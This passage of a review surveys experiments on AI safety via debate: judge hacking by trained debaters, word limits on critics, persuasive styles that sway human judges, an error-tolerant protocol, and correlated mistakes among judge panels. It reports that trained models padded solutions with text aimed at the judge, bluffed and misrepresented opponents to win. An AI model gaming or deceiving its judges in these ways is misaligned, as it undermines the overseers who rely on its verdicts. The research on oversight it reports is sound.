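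Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and both may reflect how capable the models are. The gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points, because the judge did better without a critic than it had under the original prompt.

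After seeing the critic's assessment, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic. A developer could therefore have got similar results by using the critic's verdict directly. In a later online discussion, the researchers suspected that the judges were largely following the critic, since the judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. Those questions were probably harder too, which could explain part of the drop. A separate judge is meant to guard against the possibility that a critic might be dishonest, but this experiment gave the critics no reason to mislead.

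### Why later rounds added nothing

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge with only the solution and the critic's first assessment. In the successful pairings, this made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A concrete objection can settle a programming question immediately, because once the critic has named an input on which the program fails, the judge can check it and the proposer has little left to say. If the critic knows no more than the judge, it has nothing new to add in further rounds.

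Other experiments with AI judges had similar results. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Arnesen and colleagues' judges were as accurate after one round as after two. In the theory of debate, later rounds matter because each one narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it. None of these experiments required the debaters to narrow the dispute, so they show only that more free-form argument adds little.

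For people, the evidence is less clear. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop and scored them by

score = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Another round was worth the penalty if it raised *p* from 80% to about 83%. In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. More rounds might have prevented some of these mistakes, though the experiment did not test this directly.

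### The dispute over the measure

In the same online discussion, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1. Judges score higher on this measure when their verdicts are evenly divided, and they tend to agree with a lone adviser, so it could make debate look better than it is. If half the solutions are right and judges guess at random, a judge who approves half of the solutions has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves 90% has about 0.40, although both are right half the time.

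The researchers replied with two checks. First, they calculated how accurate random judges would be on the code problems if they approved solutions as often as the larger Qwen pairing's judge did, which was 79.0% of the time in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random judges would score 49.8% and 48.7%, so the difference in approval rates explains only about one of the 14 points. Second, they reported balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, which is 50% for any judge that guesses at random. Debate's gains in the three successful pairings were 14.3, 14.0 and 13.1 points in balanced accuracy, and 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points in plain accuracy. Debate therefore improved accuracy by both measures, though the size of the improvement depends on the measure.

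The same person who criticized the study argued that a critic free to agree with the proposer is more like an additional grader than an opponent. The researchers accepted that their format is not adversarial. Their results are therefore good evidence for giving a judge a second opinion, but weaker evidence about debates in which one side must defend a falsehood.

### What would settle the question

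Experiments with human judges and with AI judges are hard to compare, because they used different questions, debaters and baselines. Carro and colleagues came closest to using the same design for both, but their AI judges already knew most of the answers. A better experiment would give people and models the same debates, on questions whose answers the experimenters knew but neither kind of judge could work out alone. The questions could be about unpublished laboratory results, or about faults in new software that later tests had confirmed. The judges should have all the relevant material, so that a debate could not improve their accuracy merely by revealing text they had not seen.

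Every judge would answer before and after the debate, and the order of the arguments would vary. Separate groups would answer alone with the same amount of time, or hear one adviser that chose its own answer. The experimenters would calculate the score a judge would get by always accepting that adviser's answer. If judges did not beat this score after a debate, the experiment would not have shown that they could oversee the system. The experimenters would also pair the same judge with critics of different strengths to test whether the gap between critic and judge determines how much debate helps. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues varied this gap independently of other differences between models.

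Such an experiment would need many more people than most existing ones. If each person judged one question, it would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 48% and 58% accuracy. Carro and colleagues had 92 people in their main debate group and 80 in the consultancy group.

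## Can a judge withstand debaters trained to win?

Most of the debaters in those experiments were untrained. Once a developer rewards them for winning, a judge that was accurate on ordinary arguments may become vulnerable to judge hacking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* likewise argues that optimization concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

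Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to mathematics problems, and 70 are right. The judge accepts 65 of the right solutions and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 89%. The six accepted wrong solutions share some feature, such as a confident tone, and training makes this feature more common. After this training, the model still gets 70 of 100 problems right, but the judge, which has not changed, accepts 68 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The model's average reward has risen from 0.71 to 0.92, while the judge's accuracy has fallen to 74%.

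Habits of this kind seem to spread easily from one problem to another. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training runs with only a fifth of the problems. A model rewarded for true answers then got much less reward on new problems than on the ones it had practised, but for a model rewarded by a judge, the difference was small. They suggest that a judge may have the same weakness on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable problems in a large training set could teach a model bad habits that it then applies to many others.

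### Training with and without a critic

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training raised their judge's accuracy by about four percentage points. Their debaters argued for assigned answers about a story the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues instead let the model write its own solutions and tested whether those solutions improved.

One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and half were kept for testing. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

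In one comparison, the same judge rewarded Alice's solutions without hearing from a critic. In another, a program rewarded her for matching the true answer, which gives a rough ceiling on what a judge could achieve.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* and *FN* count the right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *TN* and *FP* count the wrong solutions that it rejects and accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the example of the 100 solutions, the coefficient falls from 0.74 to 0.29, while accuracy falls only from 89% to 74%.

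| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Holds |
| True answers | 77.3% | Holds |

Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer. The improvement in peak accuracy, as a share of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, was

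(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is uncertain because it combines three runs without a critic, four with one and only one with true answers. If the real ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of the researchers' range for that single run, the same two-point improvement would be about two thirds of the gap. The researchers also put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

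The results after the peak matter more in practice, because the researchers could find each peak only by using the true answers. A developer without those answers would see the reward rising and would probably train for too long. That mistake does less harm with debate.

The transcripts show that without a critic, Alice learned to add text that was aimed at the judge and had nothing to do with the mathematics. One such habit appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had retrained the judge. With a critic, Alice did not develop these habits, but she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

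Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions.

They also tried two simpler remedies without a critic. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, and the model learned to exploit this setup even faster. In the other, Alice had to write in short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from solving the problem.

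### Why the critic needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues report that their first attempts at debate training failed. Bob's critiques grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any objection he might choose. If he wins whatever she writes, correct solutions get no more reward than wrong ones, so she has nothing to learn from.

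The researchers therefore limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. He could still reason privately at any length. With these limits the judge resisted hacking, but Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

The 100-word limit leaves enough room to point to a wrong step in a calculation, but it may not leave enough to explain a subtle error to a judge who has not noticed it. At 150 words, Bob was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. A dispute about a research project or a contract might need much longer critiques, and this experiment is no evidence that a judge would withstand them.

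The limit also didn't make Bob honest. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and he often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. A second set of instructions, which told him to make the strongest case against Alice, led to the same behaviour because the reward had overridden the prompt.

Kenton and colleagues do not regard this as a failure in itself. After training they keep only Alice's first answer, so users never read Bob's critiques. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that he may lie. But they admit that he did not quite fit that role, because his critiques mixed real objections with a lot of emphatic language that did nothing to show where Alice had gone wrong.

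The judge may be part of the difficulty. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to train Bob. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So Bob could often tell which solutions were right, but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or changed its verdict too rarely.

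### A weaker judge

The gap between debaters and judges may widen as models improve. To simulate this, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and told it to answer in fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Without a critic, Alice now exploited the judge very quickly. A single critique from Bob helped, but he often bluffed, for example by claiming Alice had said things she hadn't, and the judge tended to believe him.

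The researchers then let Alice reply. With this extra turn, her accuracy on new problems came close to what the normal judge had achieved with one critique. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn. Earlier studies found that later rounds made no difference when the debaters were untrained, but a reply seems to help when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge cannot check what he says. In her replies, Alice also resorted to emphasis and accusations, even as the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

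In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. She unlearned this instruction during training and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The same happened with the weakened judge, even when Bob also had instructions to mislead. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a false answer. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn, and a model that had learned a dishonest aim in earlier training might behave differently.

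### When accuracy rises and judging gets worse

In 2026, another team ran a parallel experiment with a less reassuring result. They trained a mid-sized Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout. With this judge, it rose more with a critic than without one, but less than when the reward was based on the true answers. But in the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke twice, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in the strongest terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

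The proposer could improve while the judging got worse because training compares the rewards for different attempts, so the judge needs only to treat right solutions better than wrong ones on average. A judge that accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most of the right ones, but a right solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, makes the same argument about imperfect reward signals in general. The signal disappears only if the critic wins regardless of the solution, which is roughly what happened in the early Gemini runs without a word limit.

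Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to how hard the problems were. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most of the solutions, which they think led the other team to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left room for both the solver and the critic to improve. They also used more capable models and updated all the parameters in training.

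This explanation has some merit. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find and can win most debates only by inventing them. But by the time the Gemini debates peaked, three quarters of Alice's solutions were right too, so Bob was in much the same position. Bob had also come to control the judge's decisions on these harder problems, until the researchers limited the length of his critiques. The other team allowed 768 tokens per turn, several times Bob's longest limit.

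The word limit therefore looks like a more likely cause than the difficulty of the problems. The judge's strength probably matters too, since the same decline set in more slowly when the other team used the Qwen model itself as the judge. Separating these causes would require changing them one at a time, for instance by adding a 100-word limit to the Qwen experiment and changing nothing else. The Qwen results also come from a single run of each version, so the size of the decline could vary between runs.

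### Does the critic need training too?

Training a critic is expensive, and the critic is the debater that learns to bluff, so a developer might prefer to train only the proposer and use an ordinary model as the critic. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs and found that frozen critics did no better than no critic. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

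Arcadia Alignment came to a different result with a method that imitates training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then judged the results. To imitate a proposer under pressure to win, the researchers calculated which solution would come out on top if they drew *n* of the 50 at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one the judge liked best. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the solution with rank *r* is chosen with probability

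*P*(*r*) = (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and *n* = 1, each has a 2% chance. With *n* = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance, and a solution in the middle of the ranking has almost none. The critic's choice works the same way in reverse, favouring the critiques that hurt the proposer most. In the limit, the proposer looks for the answer that survives the strongest critique:

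max over answers *a* of (min over critiques *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*)),

where *J* is the probability the judge gives to the answer being right.

The method costs about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions, drawn from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone produced a small-scale case of judge hacking, in which the judge's approval rose and accuracy fell. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference on any of the three kinds of question.

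The extra writing does not explain all of the improvement. On programming and puzzles, debate also beat a proposer given the same amount of extra room to think, but it did not on formal proofs, where a reply from the proposer lowered accuracy.

One of the programming questions shows why a more damaging critique isn't always better. The program had to calculate the average number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, but it used the wrong formula. In the simplest case that exposes the error, two points are joined to a centre, and the formula gives 6.

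The true answer is 5. The first move reaches one of the two points. After that, each trip back through the centre takes two moves and has an even chance of reaching the other point, so getting there takes four more moves on average.

A weak critique calculated 6 for this case and so found nothing wrong, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique claimed that the answer was 4 and that the formula had therefore failed, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was wrong, but so was the stronger critique's calculation, which the judge could not redo because it had to answer in one word. Selecting critiques only by the judge's reaction would favour an equally confident false calculation against a correct program.

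The two results on untrained critics may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment's method chooses among solutions that the model already writes, one question at a time. It cannot produce a habit that spreads across thousands of problems, which is how the Gemini model defeated its judge. An untrained critic may be good enough against the solutions a model already writes but fall behind a proposer that keeps learning. Arcadia acknowledges this limitation and says its proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a trained critic to help.

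In a follow-up analysis, averaging the verdict over several ordinary critiques improved the results considerably, while selecting the harshest critiques added little in most settings. A developer could therefore try collecting several critiques of each solution from a model not trained as a critic before paying to train one. This approach still needs to be tested during real training.

### Persuasive styles and human judges

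Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people notice tactics that fool a small model, using detective stories whose culprits were known. One AI debater accused the guilty suspect and the other accused an innocent one. Each participant read a single debate and decided who had done it. The debaters could interpret the evidence in the story but not invent any.

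The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four manipulative styles, which relied on first impressions, length, faulty logic or technical language. Either the side accusing the culprit or the side accusing the innocent suspect could receive the manipulation. With two versions of each combination, this made

4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

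The analysis covers 369 people. It models the probability that a person chooses the first speaker as *σ*(*α* + *βX*), where *X* is 1 if the first speaker used the manipulative style, −1 if the second speaker did and 0 if neither did. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, *α* reflects how often the first speaker wins anyway and *β* measures the effect of the style. The average shift towards the manipulated side is

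*Δ* = ½[*σ*(*α* + *β*) − *σ*(*α* − *β*)].

A manipulative style raised a debater's win rate by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002). A debater that would normally win half its debates would therefore win about 59% of them by using it. The style helped whichever side used it, guilty or not.

None of the four styles had a significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length, but each used only part of the sample. The study therefore supports the general finding that style can sway people's verdicts, but it does not show which styles are dangerous.

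The selection of debates also affects how to interpret the 8.6 points. Before showing a manipulated debate to people, the researchers tested it on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they rewrote it. An unselected attempt at manipulation would probably have a smaller effect. But trained debaters would also keep the tactics that work, so the selection makes the experiment more realistic in this respect. Debaters trained directly on human verdicts could be even more effective.

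But Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use, and did not study whether debaters would learn them. The Gemini and Qwen experiments suggest that critics do learn to use length and emphasis when these work on an AI judge. Both sides might also adopt the same style in training, so that the effects largely cancel out. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they only ever manipulated one side.

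Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used the manipulative style. These readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a manipulation may help people resist it, but those who recognised it may also have read more carefully.

Accuracy differed even more by speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to order, but they ran each story in only one order, with the side accusing the culprit going first in two of the four. The same difference could appear if those two mysteries were easier. Running each story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

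Participants whose written explanations concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A checklist that directs judges to such evidence might help, and the researchers point to similar proposals for courts. But some of the stories may have had more telling physical evidence, which could explain the difference in accuracy.

### Allowing for human errors that nobody can locate

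The theoretical guarantees for debate offer little protection here. The proof by Li and colleagues that honesty is the best strategy takes people's answers as given. If those answers are predictably wrong, a debater can follow the protocol perfectly and still be led to a false conclusion.

Irving points out that systematic human bias can undermine debate even before training begins. His example is AI safety research, where people love to be optimistic that a new scheme might work. That optimism would carry over into a debate about such a scheme.

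In 2025 Irving proposed a protocol that tolerates a limited amount of this error, which UK AISI described in a post on scalable oversight. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Before they start, Bob marks a set of questions. Whenever the debate asks a person one of the marked questions, Bob may overwrite the answer with anything he likes. The only restriction is that the marked questions must be rare:

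Pr[*R*(*x*) = 1] ≤ *ε* for a question *x* drawn from *μ*.

*R*(*x*) is 1 if Bob has marked question *x*, and *μ* is a distribution giving how often each question comes up. If Alice can win despite Bob's changes, her argument would also survive the same amount of human error, wherever it occurred. If the debaters have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and *ε* is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. Alice's claim depends on 300 of these questions, and she needs a majority of them. If people would answer 280 in her favour, Bob can reduce this to 180 and she still wins. If they would answer 220 in her favour, he can reduce this to 120 and she loses, even if all their answers were right. An argument that depends on only 20 answers will always lose, because Bob can overwrite all of them.

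The protocol also needs a practical way for Bob to mark questions, since a list of every possible question would be far too long. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the main question has been asked but before the debate starts, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question. Cliff returns to the saved state each time, so his answers cannot drift as the debate goes on. To enforce the limit, the developer draws sample questions from *μ* and checks how often Cliff rejects them. With a limit of 1%, he should reject about ten in a thousand at most. But Cliff would have to know before the debate starts which answers will matter in it, and that could be very hard.

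#### Which questions count

*μ* could describe the questions that people normally answer or the questions that trained debaters put to them, and the judge's error rate may be very different on the two. If 10,000 ordinary questions include 50 strange ones that people always get wrong, the error rate is only 0.5%, well within the limit. But if trained debaters steer every dispute towards those 50 questions, the judge will be wrong every time.

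Developers can avoid this mismatch by running the debates and measuring errors on the questions the debaters choose. They still have to assume that people are right about nearly all of those questions, which is much harder to defend when the debaters have learned which ones work in their favour. The questions will also change as the debaters improve, so an error rate measured early in training may not hold later.

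#### Wei Dai's objection

In the discussion of the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how experiments could establish *ε* on questions without known answers. He also doubted that many questions have arguments robust enough to win.

His example replaces the human judge with an imaginary device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and *μ* gives equal weight to all programs in an enormous collection. Only a tiny fraction of them are relevant to the one being debated, so Bob can mark all of those without coming near the limit, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the device. The example assumes that Bob marks the questions after learning the debate topic. He does so in the version with Cliff, because the developer saves the copy at that point.

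According to UK AISI's discussion page, Irving replied with two ways to choose *ε*. For some questions, developers can get better answers by spending more, for instance by giving a team of experts more time. If they also know *μ*, they can compare these answers with the usual ones and estimate how often people are wrong. The comparison will miss any error the experts share, which could well include optimism about their own field.

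The other option is for developers to raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on its task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing", but expected that developers would have to choose many safety settings this way. This method keeps the system useful but doesn't ensure that the limit is high enough. If people are wrong about 3% of the questions and the system stops making progress above 1%, developers will set *ε* below 1%, and debaters can still win with arguments that depend on the remaining errors.

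## Do separate judges and panels make independent mistakes?

Developers can also guard against a judge's errors by asking several judges and taking a vote. Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same question, and the probability of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The panel therefore errs on 2.8% of questions instead of 10%, and a panel of seven such judges errs on less than 0.3%. But if the three judges always err on the same questions, the panel still errs on 10%.

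According to the Condorcet jury theorem, voting makes a group of judges more accurate if they are usually right. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) points out that voting makes them less accurate if they are right even slightly less than half the time. A judge that is right on most questions may still be wrong more than half the time on one kind of question, and trained debaters have a reason to look for that kind.

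### When extra judges stop helping

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for how shared mistakes limit a panel:

variance = (1/*K*) × *ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*].

*K* is the number of judges and *ε* is each judge's error rate. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. The variance measures how much the share of judges who are wrong changes between questions. When judges are usually right, a smaller variance generally means that a majority is wrong on fewer questions.

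With an error rate of 10%, the formula gives these values:

| Judges | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.4 | *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 7 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.075 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.036 | 0.072 |

At a correlation of 0.8, going from three judges to seven barely changes the variance. The majority's error rate depends on how the correlation arises, so the formula alone does not give it. For example, if the judges all share a single verdict on 80% of questions and decide independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 8.6% of the time with three judges and 8.1% with seven.

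Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of other models' solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. They formed all ten possible three-judge panels from the five best. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel 89.61%, a difference of about 39 verdicts out of 64,824. If that panel's members had made independent mistakes, it would have been right about 97% of the time.

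Laddha and colleagues conclude from the small differences between the panels' scores that the best judges share most of their mistakes. The test may have made the judges more alike, because the five best came from only two model families and every judge's main task was to compare a solution with a reference answer. A debate judge has no reference answer and may make different kinds of mistakes.

### Nine judges worth two votes

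Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly, using nine models from seven companies. The result can be expressed as a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the actual number of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is 9 / 4.1, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

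In the first two tests, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more likely of two explanations, and in the fourth, the better of two answers. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how accurate the panel would have been if its judges had made independent errors. The estimate accounts for some questions being harder than others.

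| Test | Correlation | Effective votes | Panel (%) | Best judge (%) | If independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| Likelier explanation | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Better answer | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On the first set, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

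Some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible. In the first three tests, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and an ambiguous sentence can reasonably be read another way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found questions in a popular test on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and traced this kind of agreement to flaws in the test. But disputable answer keys cannot easily explain the result of Kohli's fourth test, which had fixed answers and the highest correlation of the four.

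Comparing a panel with the best judge is also a little unfair to the panel, because only someone with the answer key knows which judge is best. On the first set, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy and the panel scored 72.0%, so a developer would have done better on average using the panel than picking a judge at random. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 judges was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but was still more accurate than any of its members. A panel can therefore be useful even when its members share many mistakes, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

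### Similar mistakes across model families

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies makes their mistakes more independent. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The two judges whose errors were most alike were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9.

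*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a test that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Picking the most accurate judge from each company may therefore produce a panel whose members make similar mistakes.

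Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

*κ* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

Here *c*ₒ is the average probability that the two models give the same answer, and *c*ₑ is what that probability would be if they were independent. For questions with *n* options, and models that give the right answer an average probability of *a*₁ and *a*₂,

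*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, *κ* is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when compared only with models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for current ones, but if the trend has continued, today's judges share more mistakes than these models did.

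### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

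So a judge can favour a debater it has no connection with, and barring models from judging their own work does not prevent this. The study does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks. To prove it, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do this.

Kim and colleagues show how a judge can favour some models without preferring a style or a company. They used a judge's own answers as the answer key. Whenever a model made the same mistake as the judge, the judge marked it right, which raised the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. Models stronger than the judge lost marks, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Both errors matter for scalable oversight, where the judge is weaker than the model it assesses. The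 arguments in a debate might correct them, but the judges in this study saw no arguments.

A model may also learn more from a teacher unlike itself. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two were less similar before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the models' accuracy. This is some reason to reward debaters using the verdicts of a judge from another model family, although none of these models took part in debates.

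### Errors that agreement hides

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a developer who watches for disagreement among judges cannot detect an error they all share. Suppose three judges all score an answer 0.8 out of 1. The answer may deserve 0.8, or it may deserve 0.4 and all three judges overrate it by 0.4. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish them.

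The argument also explains why disagreement can be a good sign. Each judge's error has a part that all the judges share, with variance *C*, and a part of its own, with variance *U*. For *J* judges,

- variance of the average score's error = *C* + *U*/*J*
- average disagreement = *U*(*J* − 1)/*J*

If a panel of four judges has a *C* of 0.04 and a *U* of 0.01, its error variance is 0.0425 and its disagreement is 0.0075. If a second panel of four has a *C* of 0 and a *U* of 0.09, its error variance is 0.0225 and its disagreement is 0.0675. The second panel disagrees nine times as much, but its average score is more accurate.

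Shared errors do more harm when a model can try many answers and keep the one the panel likes best. If the average score has an error variance of *v* and no overall bias, then choosing the favourite of *K* answers overrates it on average by at most

√(2*v* ln *K*).

This limit is 1.7 times as high for 1,000 answers as for ten. Adding judges lowers *v*, but never below *C*. The result assumes that very large errors are rare. If a model adapts its answers to earlier scores, the result holds only if the judges remain equally reliable on the new answers, and they may well be less reliable when debaters are trained to win.

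### What happens when judges talk

Judges can also discuss a case before they decide, but most panels in the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues gained little from discussion. Each row of the table shows how often people gave the right answer at each stage.

| Human judges | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | After discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
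| Discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Confidence-weighted voting had the highest final accuracy, and its improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). But the researchers tested voting by grouping verdicts from people who had judged debates in the other experiments, without holding new sessions. Individuals in that pool were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so most of the improvement probably came from the debate itself. Plain voting seems to have added about one percentage point, and weighting by confidence about three more.

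In the AI panels, the researchers gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. Judges with true beliefs outnumbered those with false beliefs by one in half the panels and were outnumbered by one in the other half. Accuracy near 50% therefore results from the design and doesn't mean that the models were guessing.

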